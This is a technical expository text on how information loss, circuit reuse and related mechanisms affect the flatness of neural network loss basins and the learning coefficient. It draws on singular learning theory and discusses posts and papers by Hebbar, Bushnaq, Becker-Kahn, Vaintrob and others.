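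A footnote in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes a case where parallel gradients make the set of parameter settings that fit the labels smaller. Suppose there are three parameters and two inputs, and the settings that give a particular output form a sphere around $(-1,0,0)$ for one input and around $(1,0,0)$ for the other. For example, let each output be the squared distance from the center, and let both labels be 1. The two spheres touch at the origin, which is the only setting that fits both labels. The gradients there are $(2,0,0)$ and $(-2,0,0)$, which are parallel, so the Hessian has rank 1 and two flat directions. The loss still rises along both directions, at fourth order. The learning coefficient is 1, the same as for labels whose spheres cross in a circle, where the gradients are independent and the Hessian has rank 2. Hebbar treated such points as an edge case.

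Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, lowers the upper limit on $\lambda$ given earlier. Flat directions contribute at most one third each on average, instead of one half:

$$\frac{r}{2}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac{r}{2}+\frac{N-r}{3},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the Hessian. In a network of 100 parameters, 50 independent constraints give $\lambda=25$. If the rank falls to 21, all these limits guarantee is that $\lambda$ lies between 10.5 and about 36.8. So the rank by itself doesn't settle which of the two basins is broader.

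For merged inputs, however, a direct argument closes the gap. Take the 50 merged inputs again and hold the 20 early parameters fixed. The later layers now receive the same activations 50 times, so fitting all 50 labels is one condition on the later parameters. If the output has a bias that can be adjusted, this condition removes exactly one dimension. The solutions therefore include a set of $N-21$ dimensions. Near that set, the loss grows no faster than the square of the distance from it, which means that $\lambda$ is at most 10.5. Fifty independent constraints would have given 25. (Other training inputs would add constraints of their own in both cases.)

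This supports a claim in *[Short version] Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar's summary for advanced readers, that networks which discard enough information early are guaranteed to have particularly high-dimensional solution sets. The guarantee comes from the merge itself and wouldn't follow from low rank alone.

Merged inputs get identical outputs, so a network can merge them and still fit perfectly only if their labels are identical. If one label changes from 12 to 12.001, no solution that merges that input with the others fits perfectly. This dependence on the labels is why the argument seems at first to contradict a theorem in Yaim Cooper's *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018). According to the theorem, when a network has more parameters than data points, its global minima usually form a set whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number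 of data points. By that count, no solution has any extra dimensions.

The two results don't conflict, because the theorem only holds "usually". As stated in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), it covers smooth activation functions and squared loss, and it holds "possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data set". With $n$ examples and $b$ outputs each, the set of perfect solutions is either empty or has $bn$ fewer dimensions than parameter space. Hebbar's extra dimensions exist only for the special data that the small change removes. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) suggests using the theorem to extend its own bounds to networks with smooth activations.

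Such data are fairly common. 7 + 5 and 8 + 4 have the same sum, and thousands of photographs can have the label "cat". But house prices and temperatures rarely match to the last decimal. When a network predicts values like these, the exact argument shows no advantage from merging, so any advantage has to come from solutions that are nearly flat and fit nearly perfectly.

### How is information loss related to reuse?

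When inputs merge into the same activations, they share everything the network computes afterwards, so information loss is in a sense a form of reuse. It is a narrow form, because the later circuits receive the same activations each time and return the same result. An addition circuit is useful because it works on different arguments. It can add 7 and 5, then 3 and 4, and get different results without the two calculations ever merging.

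Reuse of this broader kind can reduce the number of constraints without losing any information. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are digits. With weights of 10 and 1, the network outputs the number the digits spell, so the 100 possible pairs give 100 different outputs. With weights of 1 and 1, it adds the digits, and the 100 pairs give only 19 different sums. The behavioral gradient on each pair is $(x_1,x_2)$ in both cases, so both networks have two independent gradients. They also have the same Hessian, so their basins have the same shape even though only the second network discards information.

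The price lists are a more awkward example. In the design with ten copies, every slot of the middle layer contains the same total, so any two baskets with the same total price merge there. In the design with one shared list, the nine unread slots contain unrelated numbers, which generally keep such baskets distinct. The shared design therefore discards less information at the middle layer, yet it has by far the broader basin, with a learning coefficient of 95 against 500. The merges in the ten-copy design don't broaden its basin because all 1,000 price weights come before them. The shared design has a broader basin because ten tasks read one list, which has little to do with whether two baskets merge.

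According to a footnote in the post, Hebbar first thought that simple circuits directly caused flat basins, and later that the two went together because simple circuits tend to discard information. Experiments had made even this looser connection look doubtful by the time Hebbar wrote the footnote. So the argument about merged inputs does not establish the broader claim about reuse.

### Lost information or redundant data?

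To explain the post to other readers, Rohin Shah compared a minimum with $N-k$ free directions to one with $N-k+5$. At the second, five data points "didn't matter", which Shah described as a bit like information loss. A commenter objected that if five examples add nothing to the rest, the data are redundant and no information has been lost. Shah agreed that the term was questionable and not one Shah would have chosen.

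The commenter's description fits some cases. The two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ from the beginning of this discussion has parallel gradients on the inputs 1 and 2. When its weights are 2 and 3, the two inputs have different activations at every layer, 2 and 4 in the middle and 6 and 12 at the output. Any weights that give the correct output for 1 also give the correct output for 2, so the second example is redundant.

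When a network merges inputs, their redundancy depends on the solution as well as on the data. On the same 50 inputs, a network that handles each one with its own parameters can have 50 independent gradients, while a merging network has at most 21. Calling the data redundant does not explain this difference between solutions, but information loss is one possible explanation.

Hebbar wrote that low rank "indicates" information loss, but Becker-Kahn objected that the argument ran only from information loss to low rank. Hebbar replied that "indicates" was meant to be weaker than "implies" and asked for plausible ways to get low rank without information loss. The two-weight network does this by multiplying weights in a row, and the digit networks do it by sharing the same weights across inputs.

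Becker-Kahn also worried that "information loss" might just be a new name for low rank. A function that cannot distinguish some of its inputs is constant on them, and a function that is constant along some direction has a derivative of zero in that direction. On this view, defining information loss as merging inputs comes close to assuming the conclusion.

But merging concerns how activations change with the *input*, whereas the rank of $G$ concerns how outputs change with the *parameters*. In the three-parameter network $b+cwx$ with $w=0$, the output doesn't change with the input, yet the gradients on $x=1$ and $x=2$ are independent. In the two-weight network, the output does change with the input, but the gradients are dependent. So merging and low rank can each occur without the other. The connection between them is therefore a tendency that holds under certain conditions, and low rank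 on its own is poor evidence that a network has discarded anything.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested a version of the connection in trained classifiers. Late in training, the activations of all images in a class often gather around a single point in the layer before the output, which is called *neural collapse*. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs and suppressed this collapse by adding a loss term that rewarded the network for keeping images of the same class apart. Accuracy did not suffer, and neither did *relative flatness*, a measure of curvature in the last layer's weights that accounts for their size, so the last layer can be just as flat without neural collapse.

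This result is consistent with Hebbar's bound. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, nearly all of them before the layer in question, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The merge happens far too late in the network for a parameter count to guarantee any dependence.

Han and colleagues also prove that complete neural collapse leads to relative flatness, which sounds like direct support for Hebbar. For $k$ classes whose centers lie at distance $M$ from their common mean, and classifier weights of scale $s$, their measure of curvature (lower is flatter) is at most

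$$s^2k^3M^4\,\frac{e^{-q}}{\bigl(1+(k-1)e^{-q}\bigr)^2},\qquad q=sM^2\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

With ten classes and $M=1$, this limit is about 90 for $s=5$, about 1.5 for $s=10$ and about 0.00009 for $s=20$. The images of each class have merged completely in all three cases, and only the size of the weights differs. The limit falls because larger weights make the classifier more confident. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probabilities for that class, becomes flat. A confident classifier could reach a flat loss without merging any images, which would explain why suppressing the merging made no difference.

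### What does the argument assume about networks?

Part of Becker-Kahn's criticism concerned the loss function. The Hessian and $G$ have the same rank at a perfect fit under squared error, but their ranks can differ in other cases. In the exchange that followed, Hebbar extended the equality to losses that are sums of terms, each depending on a single output. For a classifier, Hebbar proposed treating the final probabilities as the outputs instead of the raw scores that produce them.

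Classifiers trained on definite labels remain a difficulty. Their cross-entropy reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely large weights, so there is no perfect solution at which to calculate the rank. Hebbar acknowledged largely ignoring such cases, but expected a similar result when following the directions in which the weights grow.

Becker-Kahn also objected that the submersion theorem applies only when a network has more parameters than outputs to fit, counted over the whole training set, and that it is common to have far more data than parameters. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* describes having more parameters than data as normal practice. Both cases occur. The ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters to fit 500,000 outputs (ten for each of 50,000 images), while large language models typically train on many more words than they have parameters. Hebbar accepted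 the objection and said the post should have stated at the start that it was about networks with more parameters than data.

This objection does not affect the limit on merged inputs, because the calculation does not use the total number of parameters. With 20 early parameters and 19 groups, at most 39 gradients are independent, whether there are 100 examples or a million. But a network with too few parameters to fit its data perfectly cannot reach zero loss, so its Hessian has the additional term that depends on its errors.

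Becker-Kahn's broadest criticism was that the written argument treats a network as an arbitrary smooth function. The argument uses a few lines of calculus and linear algebra, but no facts about random initialization, gradient descent or how layers and activations work. Becker-Kahn therefore expected it to yield only simple facts that hold for almost any smooth function, and thought better results would need substantial facts about networks. Hebbar agreed about the written part, but replied that it was groundwork for a claim in an accompanying video, which examines how degeneracy arises in ReLU networks.

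One elementary fact about networks already makes a large difference: weights multiply their inputs. Suppose a network feeds 784 pixels into a first layer of 100 ReLU units, each with a bias. This layer has 78,500 parameters. If 6,000 images merge there, counting parameters guarantees nothing, because 6,000 is far less than 78,501. But the gradient for a first-layer weight is the value of its pixel times the sensitivity of the output to its unit. Merged images have the same sensitivities, since the rest of the network processes them identically. Their gradients can therefore differ only through the 784 pixel values, and at most 785 of the 6,000 are independent. (This limits the Hessian's rank, so some of the flat directions may still rise at higher order.)

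Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, use the same fact to argue in the other direction, from flatness to a kind of information loss. They measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a perfect fit under squared error, this is proportional to the average squared length of the behavioral gradients, so a flat minimum has short gradients. If $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, then

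$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

The left side measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. If the gradient with respect to the weights is small, and the weights are not too large compared with the input, nearby inputs must produce similar outputs.

This comes closest to the converse that Becker-Kahn found missing, but it uses different definitions of flatness and information loss. Flatness means a small total curvature instead of few curved directions, and information loss means a weak response to small changes instead of identical activations. Total curvature also depends on the size of the weights. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues of the Hessian add up to 65 with weights 2 and 3 but to 185 with weights 1 and 6, although the function is the same and its output changes by 6 for each unit of input in both cases. Chen and colleagues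 point out that lower sharpness therefore does not always imply more compression.

In their experiments, flatness and compression mostly went together. Late in the training of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, sharpness and sensitivity to the input fell together. In some runs, however, the network kept contracting small volumes of inputs after sharpness had stopped falling, which suggests that something besides flatness contributed. They also found no significant correlation between compression and relative flatness, the measure Han and colleagues used, so whether there is a connection depends on the measure. They warn that cross-entropy can make networks with large weights look deceptively flat, which is another reason to be cautious about the theorem on neural collapse.

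Lucius Bushnaq had suggested a looser version of the claim in a comment on Hebbar's post, in which a network with less information for telling data points apart tends to have a broader basin, even if no inputs merge exactly. Hebbar ended up close to this position. In a late reply to Becker-Kahn's critical post, Hebbar said that the original post had not held up well and no longer believed that the precise claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate form seemed salvageable to Hebbar, with low rank replaced by something like a small determinant, which nearly dependent gradients also produce. But Hebbar doubted the value of even that version, because other ways of framing the problem looked better by then.

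## Which features of a network's activity leave its weights free to vary?

Hebbar's argument is based on which inputs a network treats alike. In a 2022 post that built on Hebbar's, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a coauthor started instead from what each parameter contributes to the output. They concluded that when a network fits its data perfectly, the breadth of its basin depends on how many independent "features" the network has and how large they are.

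### Features as entries of the gradient

Their example has three parameters:

$$f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x.$$

The behavioral gradient is $(1,\,x,\,\cos x)$, and each entry counts as a feature. For squared error, each entry of the Hessian is twice the average product of two features over the training inputs. Two features are orthogonal if their average product is zero. The Hessian's eigenvectors give mutually orthogonal combinations of the features, and the curvature along each eigenvector is twice the mean square of its combination. Large combinations therefore make the basin steep, small ones make it shallow, and a combination that is zero on every training input gives a free direction.

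The training inputs determine which of these occurs. If every input is a multiple of $2\pi$, $\cos x$ is always 1, so raising $\theta_0$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount doesn't change any output. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, $\cos x$ varies only between 0.995 and 1, and the three curvatures are about 4, 0.007 and 0.000002. The Hessian has full rank, but the parameters can move about 9 units along the shallowest direction before the loss reaches 0.0001.

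The post also gives a reason for the looser link to information loss that Bushnaq suggested in a comment on Hebbar's post. Features computed from the same parts of the input are more likely to be dependent.

A commenter objected that "feature" here just means an entry of the gradient. This is easy to miss in the example because its output is linear in the parameters, so the entries are fixed functions of $x$ that could naturally be called features. In the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, the entries are $3x$ and $2x$ when the weights are 2 and 3, but $6x$ and $x$ when they are 1 and 6, so the "features" differ even though the network computes the same function.

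The objection is correct. The result restates the formula for the Hessian, and connecting gradient entries with anything a network represents takes further work. The post also acknowledges that features in different layers stop combining linearly beyond second order, and it suggests looking for independent features within one layer at a time.

### An activation times a backward derivative

Bushnaq and colleagues took up that suggestion in 2024. In a fully connected layer, each unit $i$ adds up the activations $a_j$ of the layer before, weighted by $W_{ij}$, to get its total input $p_i$. By the chain rule,

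$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}}=b_i\,a_j,\qquad b_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}.$$

The *backward derivative* $b_i$ is the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's total input. If $a_j$ is 2 and $b_i$ is 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06.

A small change $\delta W$ to a layer's weights alters the network's output by $b^{\top}(\delta W)\,a$, where $a$ holds the layer's input activations and $b$ the backward derivatives. This is zero on every input if $(\delta W)\,a$ is always zero, or if the later layers never respond to the change it makes. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute some of the directions in which weights can vary freely to the activations, some to the backward derivatives and some to the way ReLU units switch on and off. They offer these as a starting point and do not expect them to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

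### Unused dimensions in the activations

Suppose a layer has 512 units, but its activations on the training data span only 400 dimensions. If the layer feeds 512 units, their weights on the other 112 dimensions can take any value without affecting the network's output on that data. After a suitable rotation of coordinates, $112\times512=57{,}344$ of the 262,144 weights are free.

In the simplest case, two units always have equal activations. If a receiving unit's weight on one increases by 5 and its weight on the other decreases by 5, its total input stays the same, so nothing downstream changes. The same holds for equal and opposite changes of any size.

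New inputs may use dimensions that were idle in training, and then the free weights affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes these weights toward zero, which makes the network ignore variation it never saw in training. (With the penalty included, the quantity that training minimizes does rise along these directions. They are free only as far as fitting the data is concerned.)

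Information loss can leave dimensions unused. If a layer merges the 100 pairs of digits into their 19 sums, it has at most 19 different activation vectors, so at least 493 of its 512 dimensions are unused. But a layer that merges its inputs into 600 groups may have no unused dimensions, because 600 vectors can span all 512. A layer can also have unused dimensions without losing any information, since activations that all lie on one line can still differ for every input.

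Reuse is not the obvious cause either, because a network can free weights by duplicating a result instead of sharing it. In the price-list network with ten copies, all ten slots contain the same total, so their activations occupy one dimension out of ten, which frees $9\times10=90$ routing weights.

### Directions that later layers ignore

The backward derivatives allow a similar count. If they occupy only 300 of the 512 dimensions at the receiving layer, then $212\times512=108{,}544$ weights are free to first order. Together with the unused activation dimensions, this leaves at most $400\times300=120{,}000$ constraints. (The two sets of free directions overlap in $112\times212=23{,}744$ dimensions, so adding them would count those twice.)

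Reuse broadens the basin in the price-list network by confining the backward derivatives to fewer dimensions. With one shared list, every task reads slot 1, so the derivatives occupy one dimension out of ten and the 900 price weights in the other nine slots are free to vary. Information loss can have the same effect, because weights that only influence what the next layer discards are also free to vary.

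However, this kind of freedom is less secure, because changing the weight can change the backward derivative. For example, a unit might square its total input, $f(x)=(wx)^2$, with $w=0$ and every label 0. Its backward derivative, $2wx$, is zero on every input, so the Hessian is zero. But the loss is proportional to $w^4$, so the learning coefficient is 1/4 instead of the 0 that a free weight would give.

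If a ReLU unit is off for every training input, the weights that feed it are more reliably free to vary, because the unit stays off throughout a whole region of weight space.

Bushnaq and colleagues also write that when the derivatives between two later layers lose a dimension, the derivatives reaching earlier layers must lose one too. This is true of linear networks, but ReLU units can restore the missing dimension. Suppose the output depends on only one of the two units in the last hidden layer, and that unit is the sum of two ReLU units in the layer below. If some inputs activate only the first ReLU unit and others activate only the second, the derivatives of the output with respect to their preactivations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which span both dimensions. So losing a dimension late in a network doesn't guarantee free weights in earlier layers.

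### ReLU units that switch together

Two ReLU units in a layer are *synchronized* if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. A block of synchronized units acts like a piece of a linear network with a single on-off switch, so we can mix the units without changing the network's output.

Suppose two synchronized units have total inputs of 3 and 4 on some example, and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. Together they contribute $3v_1+4v_2$. Now add half of the second unit's incoming weights to those of the first, which raises the first unit's total input to 5, and subtract half of $v_1$ from $v_2$. The contribution is

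$$5v_1+4\bigl(v_2-\tfrac12v_1\bigr)=3v_1+4v_2,$$

as before. The same change works on every training input, because the two units are always on or off together.

Each unit in a block can take on a share of every unit in the block, including itself, so a block of $s$ independent units has $s^2$ free directions. Ten blocks of four give $10\times4^2=160$. Of these, 40 exist in any layer of 40 ReLU units, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones never changes the output. Synchronization adds the other 120. If all 40 units were synchronized, there would be 1,600 free directions. (If the units in a block are not independent, some of this freedom is already in the count for unused activation dimensions.)

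*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) derives the same squares differently. For networks with one hidden layer, no biases and two patterns of active units, it groups the units by whether they are active in only the first pattern, only the second, or both. The number of free directions is at least the sum of the squared group sizes. One example network has three inputs, four hidden units and three outputs, so it has 24 parameters, and the count predicts 18 constraints and 6 free directions.

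Something similar happens with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. A head with 64 internal dimensions has $64^2=4{,}096$ free directions in any transformer, because changes to the matrix that reads its information can be offset by changes to the matrix that writes it. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, two heads that always attend to the same positions can also mix their information, which adds another $2\times4{,}096=8{,}192$ free directions.

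Synchronization is poor evidence of reuse, because the ten blocks of four might be ten separate circuits that each switch on for one task. Synchronization also doesn't require information loss, since a block that is on for every input can pass on everything it receives.

The price-list network makes it possible to see all three sources of freedom side by side, because a linear layer behaves like a single block that is always on:

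| Source of free directions | Ten copies | One shared list, nine unread slots |
|---|---|---|
| Unused activation dimensions | 90 | 0 |
| Slots that no task reads | 0 | 900 |
| Rescaling and mixing the slots | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 910 |

Sharing a circuit removes the 90 free routing weights that came from duplication but adds 900 free price weights. Most of this advantage comes from information the network no longer uses.

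A separate question is how often trained networks have any of this freedom exactly. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) measured the number of dimensions that the behavioral gradients span and found that it fell short of the parameter count only by the one rescaling per ReLU unit. Random data gave the same result. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, this number is determined by which units are on for which inputs. The exceptions have zero volume, and they include settings with exactly unread slots. These exceptions can still matter because perfect solutions usually have zero volume too, but a useful count has to include directions that are only nearly free.

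### Allowing a small tolerance

To say what "nearly free" means, Bushnaq and colleagues use their behavioral loss. In terms of the network's original parameters $\theta^*$, it is

$$L_B(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|f(x_i,\theta)-f(x_i,\theta^*)\bigr\|^2.$$

The behavioral loss is zero at $\theta^*$ even if training stopped early or the network makes errors. The term that errors add to the ordinary Hessian therefore vanishes, and the curvature depends only on the behavioral gradients. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference in this loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Scherlis and Belrose use a loss of this kind to estimate volumes around networks that are far from any minimum.

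With $V(\epsilon)$ now the volume of parameters whose behavioral loss is below $\epsilon$, the learning coefficient at tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$\lambda_B(\epsilon)=\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),$$

which is the slope of the volume on a plot with logarithmic axes. The effective parameter count is $N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon)=2\lambda_B(\epsilon)$.

If the loss is allowed to rise by a tolerance $\epsilon$, weights on small activations have more freedom to vary. Suppose the activations along some direction have a typical size of $s$, and the output responds to the receiving unit at a rate of about 1. Changing a weight on that direction by $\Delta$ adds about $s^2\Delta^2$ to the loss, so $\Delta$ can be as large as $\sqrt{\epsilon}/s$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a weight can move by 0.01 if its direction has size 1, and by 10 if its direction has size 0.001. Bushnaq and colleagues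 treat directions smaller than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ as unused. Similarly, units that disagree on only a few inputs can count as synchronized.

Their illustration of how the count depends on the tolerance has one parameter and the loss

$$L(w)=c^2w^2+w^4,$$

where $c$ is small. Close to zero the quadratic term dominates and $\lambda$ is 1/2. Further out the quartic term dominates and $\lambda$ is 1/4. The two terms are equal at $w=c$, where the loss is $2c^4$, so the crossover lies near $\epsilon=c^4$. The paper prints $c^{1/4}$ instead, which appears to be a slip. If $w$ is the point where the loss reaches $\epsilon$, the exact coefficient is

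$$\lambda(\epsilon)=\frac{c^2+w^2}{2c^2+4w^2}.$$

For $c=0.1$, the crossover should be near 0.0001, while the printed threshold would put it at 0.56:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Largest allowed $w$ | $\lambda(\epsilon)$ | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, more than fifty times below the printed threshold, the parameter still counts as about half. (The paper's volume for small tolerances, $2\sqrt{\epsilon}/c^2$, should likewise be $2\sqrt{\epsilon}/c$. This does not affect the exponent.)

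The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also roughly determines how many bits are needed to store a network's weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives that specifying the parameters within a tolerance $\epsilon$ takes about $\lambda\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. With constants left out, at a tolerance of 0.0001 the ten price-list copies need about 6,600 bits, or 6 per weight, and the shared design needs about 1,300, or just over 1 per weight.

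Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance to suit the question, for example by training several networks from different random starts and basing the tolerance on the variation between them. Two recent studies show that much depends on which tolerance is chosen.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with ten hidden units. They counted how many directions they had to keep to recover a given performance, starting with those in which the behavioral loss curves most steeply. Each extra hidden unit added 21 parameters, but only 10.8 necessary directions up to the teacher's width and 1.7 beyond it. When they estimated from the data where this slower growth began, they got 9.5 units, close to the true ten. The slowdown disappeared at tight tolerances, because many directions of slight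 curvature also became necessary.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the count rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, from 26,506 in the narrowest network to 152,970 in the widest. Matveev and colleagues take this to mean that the networks were still limited by their capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracies, which stayed between 96.7% and 97.1% for all but the narrowest.

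In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured the curvature of the KL version of the behavioral loss in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They found no gap between steep and shallow directions. Between the two sharpest settings they compare, lowering the curvature threshold a hundredfold raised the effective parameter count about sixteenfold, so in a model like this the count means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

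### Using free directions to interpret networks

If many of a network's weights can change without affecting its output, we can learn little about its computation from their exact values. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this freedom by changing the coordinates of each layer. They dropped directions in which the activations hardly vary or to which the next layer hardly responds, and chose the remaining coordinates so that few of them would interact. This isolated more relevant features with sparser interactions than a standard method did, both on a small image classifier and on a network trained to do addition that wraps around, as on a clock. It brought no substantial improvement on two language models.

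The method also leaves some of the freedom in place. Shirodkar (2026) points out in *Dead Directions* that the underlying construction removes dependence among activations and among backward derivatives, but identifies the freedom from synchronized ReLU units without removing it.

A direction with no curvature may not be free. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) moves a trained network's parameters along such a direction and measures how quickly the curvature returns. If the loss rises as the distance to the power $2k$, the direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to the learning coefficient when it is independent of the others. The squaring unit has $k=2$ and contributes 1/4. In a transformer block where the theoretical value of $k$ was also 2, the measured value was 1.95. Moving a single weight instead of the right combination of weights gave 1.26, so the method depends on finding the direction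 first.

Later interpretability work looks for weights that are free to vary on some inputs but not on others. For example, a weight can be essential when the network adds numbers but irrelevant when it processes a sentence about the weather. Such a weight counts as constrained under the learning coefficient, which measures freedom over the whole training distribution. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that splits a network's parameters into components so that as few as possible are needed for any one input.

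Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. For each input, they check whether the model's output is preserved when an adversary removes the components thought to be unneeded in the most damaging way it can find. A component may be unneeded because the activations are zero along the directions it reads or because the ReLU units it feeds are off. Many of the components they found in attention layers span several heads, so counting heads would not show which computations the model reuses. Counting the inputs that need each component comes closer to measuring reuse.

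## When does reuse fail to broaden a basin, or narrow it?

The argument that sharing broadens a basin compares $p+Tr$ constrained parameters with sharing to $Tp$ without it. It assumes that parameters no circuit needs are free to vary, that every constraint narrows the basin equally however steeply the loss rises, that a shared circuit has to meet no more requirements than a private copy, and that rare inputs constrain a network as much as common ones. Each assumption can fail, sometimes badly enough that sharing narrows the basin.

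### The cost of silencing spare parts

When ten tasks share one price list, nine of the network's ten slots are spare. A network with a single slot would have 110 weights but only 109 constraints, because rescaling the prices and the routing weights in opposite directions leaves the answers unchanged. The network with ten slots has 190 constraints, and the extra 81 keep the contents of the nine spare slots from affecting the answers.

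Ninety routing weights connect the spare slots to the tasks, but the shared price list can cancel one change per slot, the one that affects all ten tasks equally. That leaves nine constraints per spare slot. (The 90 routing constraints counted earlier are these 81 plus nine that keep the tasks reading the shared list in equal proportion.)

Emptying the spare slots lowers the Hessian's rank to 109 but, as explained earlier, doesn't lower the effective parameter count. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives $\lambda=\tfrac{109}{2}+\tfrac{81}{2}=95$, where the first term comes from implementing the function and the second from keeping the spare slots from affecting the output.

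The cost of silence grows with the width of the layer. Keeping the ten tasks and 100 goods but adding slots gives these counts:

| Slots | Weights | Effective count, broadest solution | Effective count, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2,200 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,500 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 980 | 1,000 |
| 109 or more | 11,990 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 |

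Spare slots don't raise the exponent for the ten copies, because changing a task's own price list can cancel any effect of a spare slot on that task. A shared list can't be adjusted for one task alone. With 109 or more slots, the ten copies are as broad as any solution, and sharing no longer has an advantage in the exponent. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of units, so this would be a serious problem for the reuse argument if those units were linear.

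The number of parameters a silent unit constrains depends on the kind of unit. A lone linear neuron that the network uses constrains as many parameters as its inputs plus its outputs, minus one. It is silent if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, so keeping it silent constrains only as many parameters as the smaller of its number of inputs and number of outputs. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the neuron constrains 109 parameters when used and 10 when silent. With 512 of each, it constrains 1,023 when used and 512 when silent, so silencing the neuron frees only about half of its parameters.

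A ReLU unit can be silent without increasing the exponent, because when a unit is off for every input, its incoming and outgoing weights can vary without changing the network's output. In an example from Aoyagi, a unit's total input is $-x_1-x_2-1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never negative. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the two incoming weights and the bias can each move by up to a third without switching the unit on, and the outgoing weight can take any value.

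The price-list network could use the same trick, because nobody buys a negative quantity of anything. If its slots were ReLU units, a slot full of negative prices would be off for every basket. Nine such slots would bring the effective count down to 109. This isn't quite free, however. Keeping 900 weights negative halves the range of each, which divides the volume by $2^{900}$, or about $10^{271}$. At a tolerance of 0.01, the 81 constraints that it replaces would have divided the volume by only $10^{81}$. (A bias would make this much cheaper, since one very negative number can switch off a whole slot.)

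Smooth units such as tanh are never completely off, and people who study them have disagreed about how much silencing them adds to the learning coefficient. In *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory), Vaintrob considered a network with one input, 128 tanh units and one output, trained to output zero everywhere. The output is $\sum_h a_h\tanh(b_h x)$. Setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero lets the 128 incoming weights take any value, and Vaintrob concluded that the learning coefficient was 64, as if each unit had to be silenced separately.

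Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, objected in a comment under Vaintrob's post that the coefficient is much lower. Vaintrob agreed, adding that Sumio Watanabe had sent the same correction by email. For $H$ tanh units with one input and one output, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact value

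$$\lambda=\frac{H+q^2+q}{4q+2},$$

where $q$ is the square root of $H$ rounded down. For 128 units $q=11$ and $\lambda$ is about 5.65, so silencing all of them costs about as much as 11 ordinary parameters.

The units are cheap to silence because they can cancel one another. For small weights, the output is

$$x\sum_h a_hb_h-\frac{x^3}{3}\sum_h a_hb_h^3+\cdots$$

and it is enough for each of these sums to be near zero. The later sums contain high powers of the incoming weights, so shrinking those weights a little makes them negligible. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the cheapest compromise shrinks all 128 incoming weights to a size of about $\epsilon^{1/46}$ and constrains the first eleven sums. Shrinking the weights adds 2.78 to $\lambda$ and constraining the sums adds 2.87, which together make 5.65.

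Vaintrob conceded the number but maintained the post's main point, that the limiting coefficient describes such a network only with far more data than is realistic. The same calculation supports this point. At a tolerance of 0.0001, $\epsilon^{1/46}$ is 0.82, so the weights have hardly shrunk. Shrinking them to 0.1 would take a tolerance of $10^{-46}$. Vaintrob instead split the output into a series of standard curves whose sizes fall quickly, so that only the first few matter at any practical tolerance. The measured coefficient should then grow with the square of the logarithm of the amount of data. The results of a sampling experiment matched this prediction, though Vaintrob called such measurements finicky.

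Gerraty was willing to accept this for the tanh network but not as a general rule. The coefficient can be independent of width in a linear network and in some ReLU networks, so the data needed to reach the limit need not grow rapidly with width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks.

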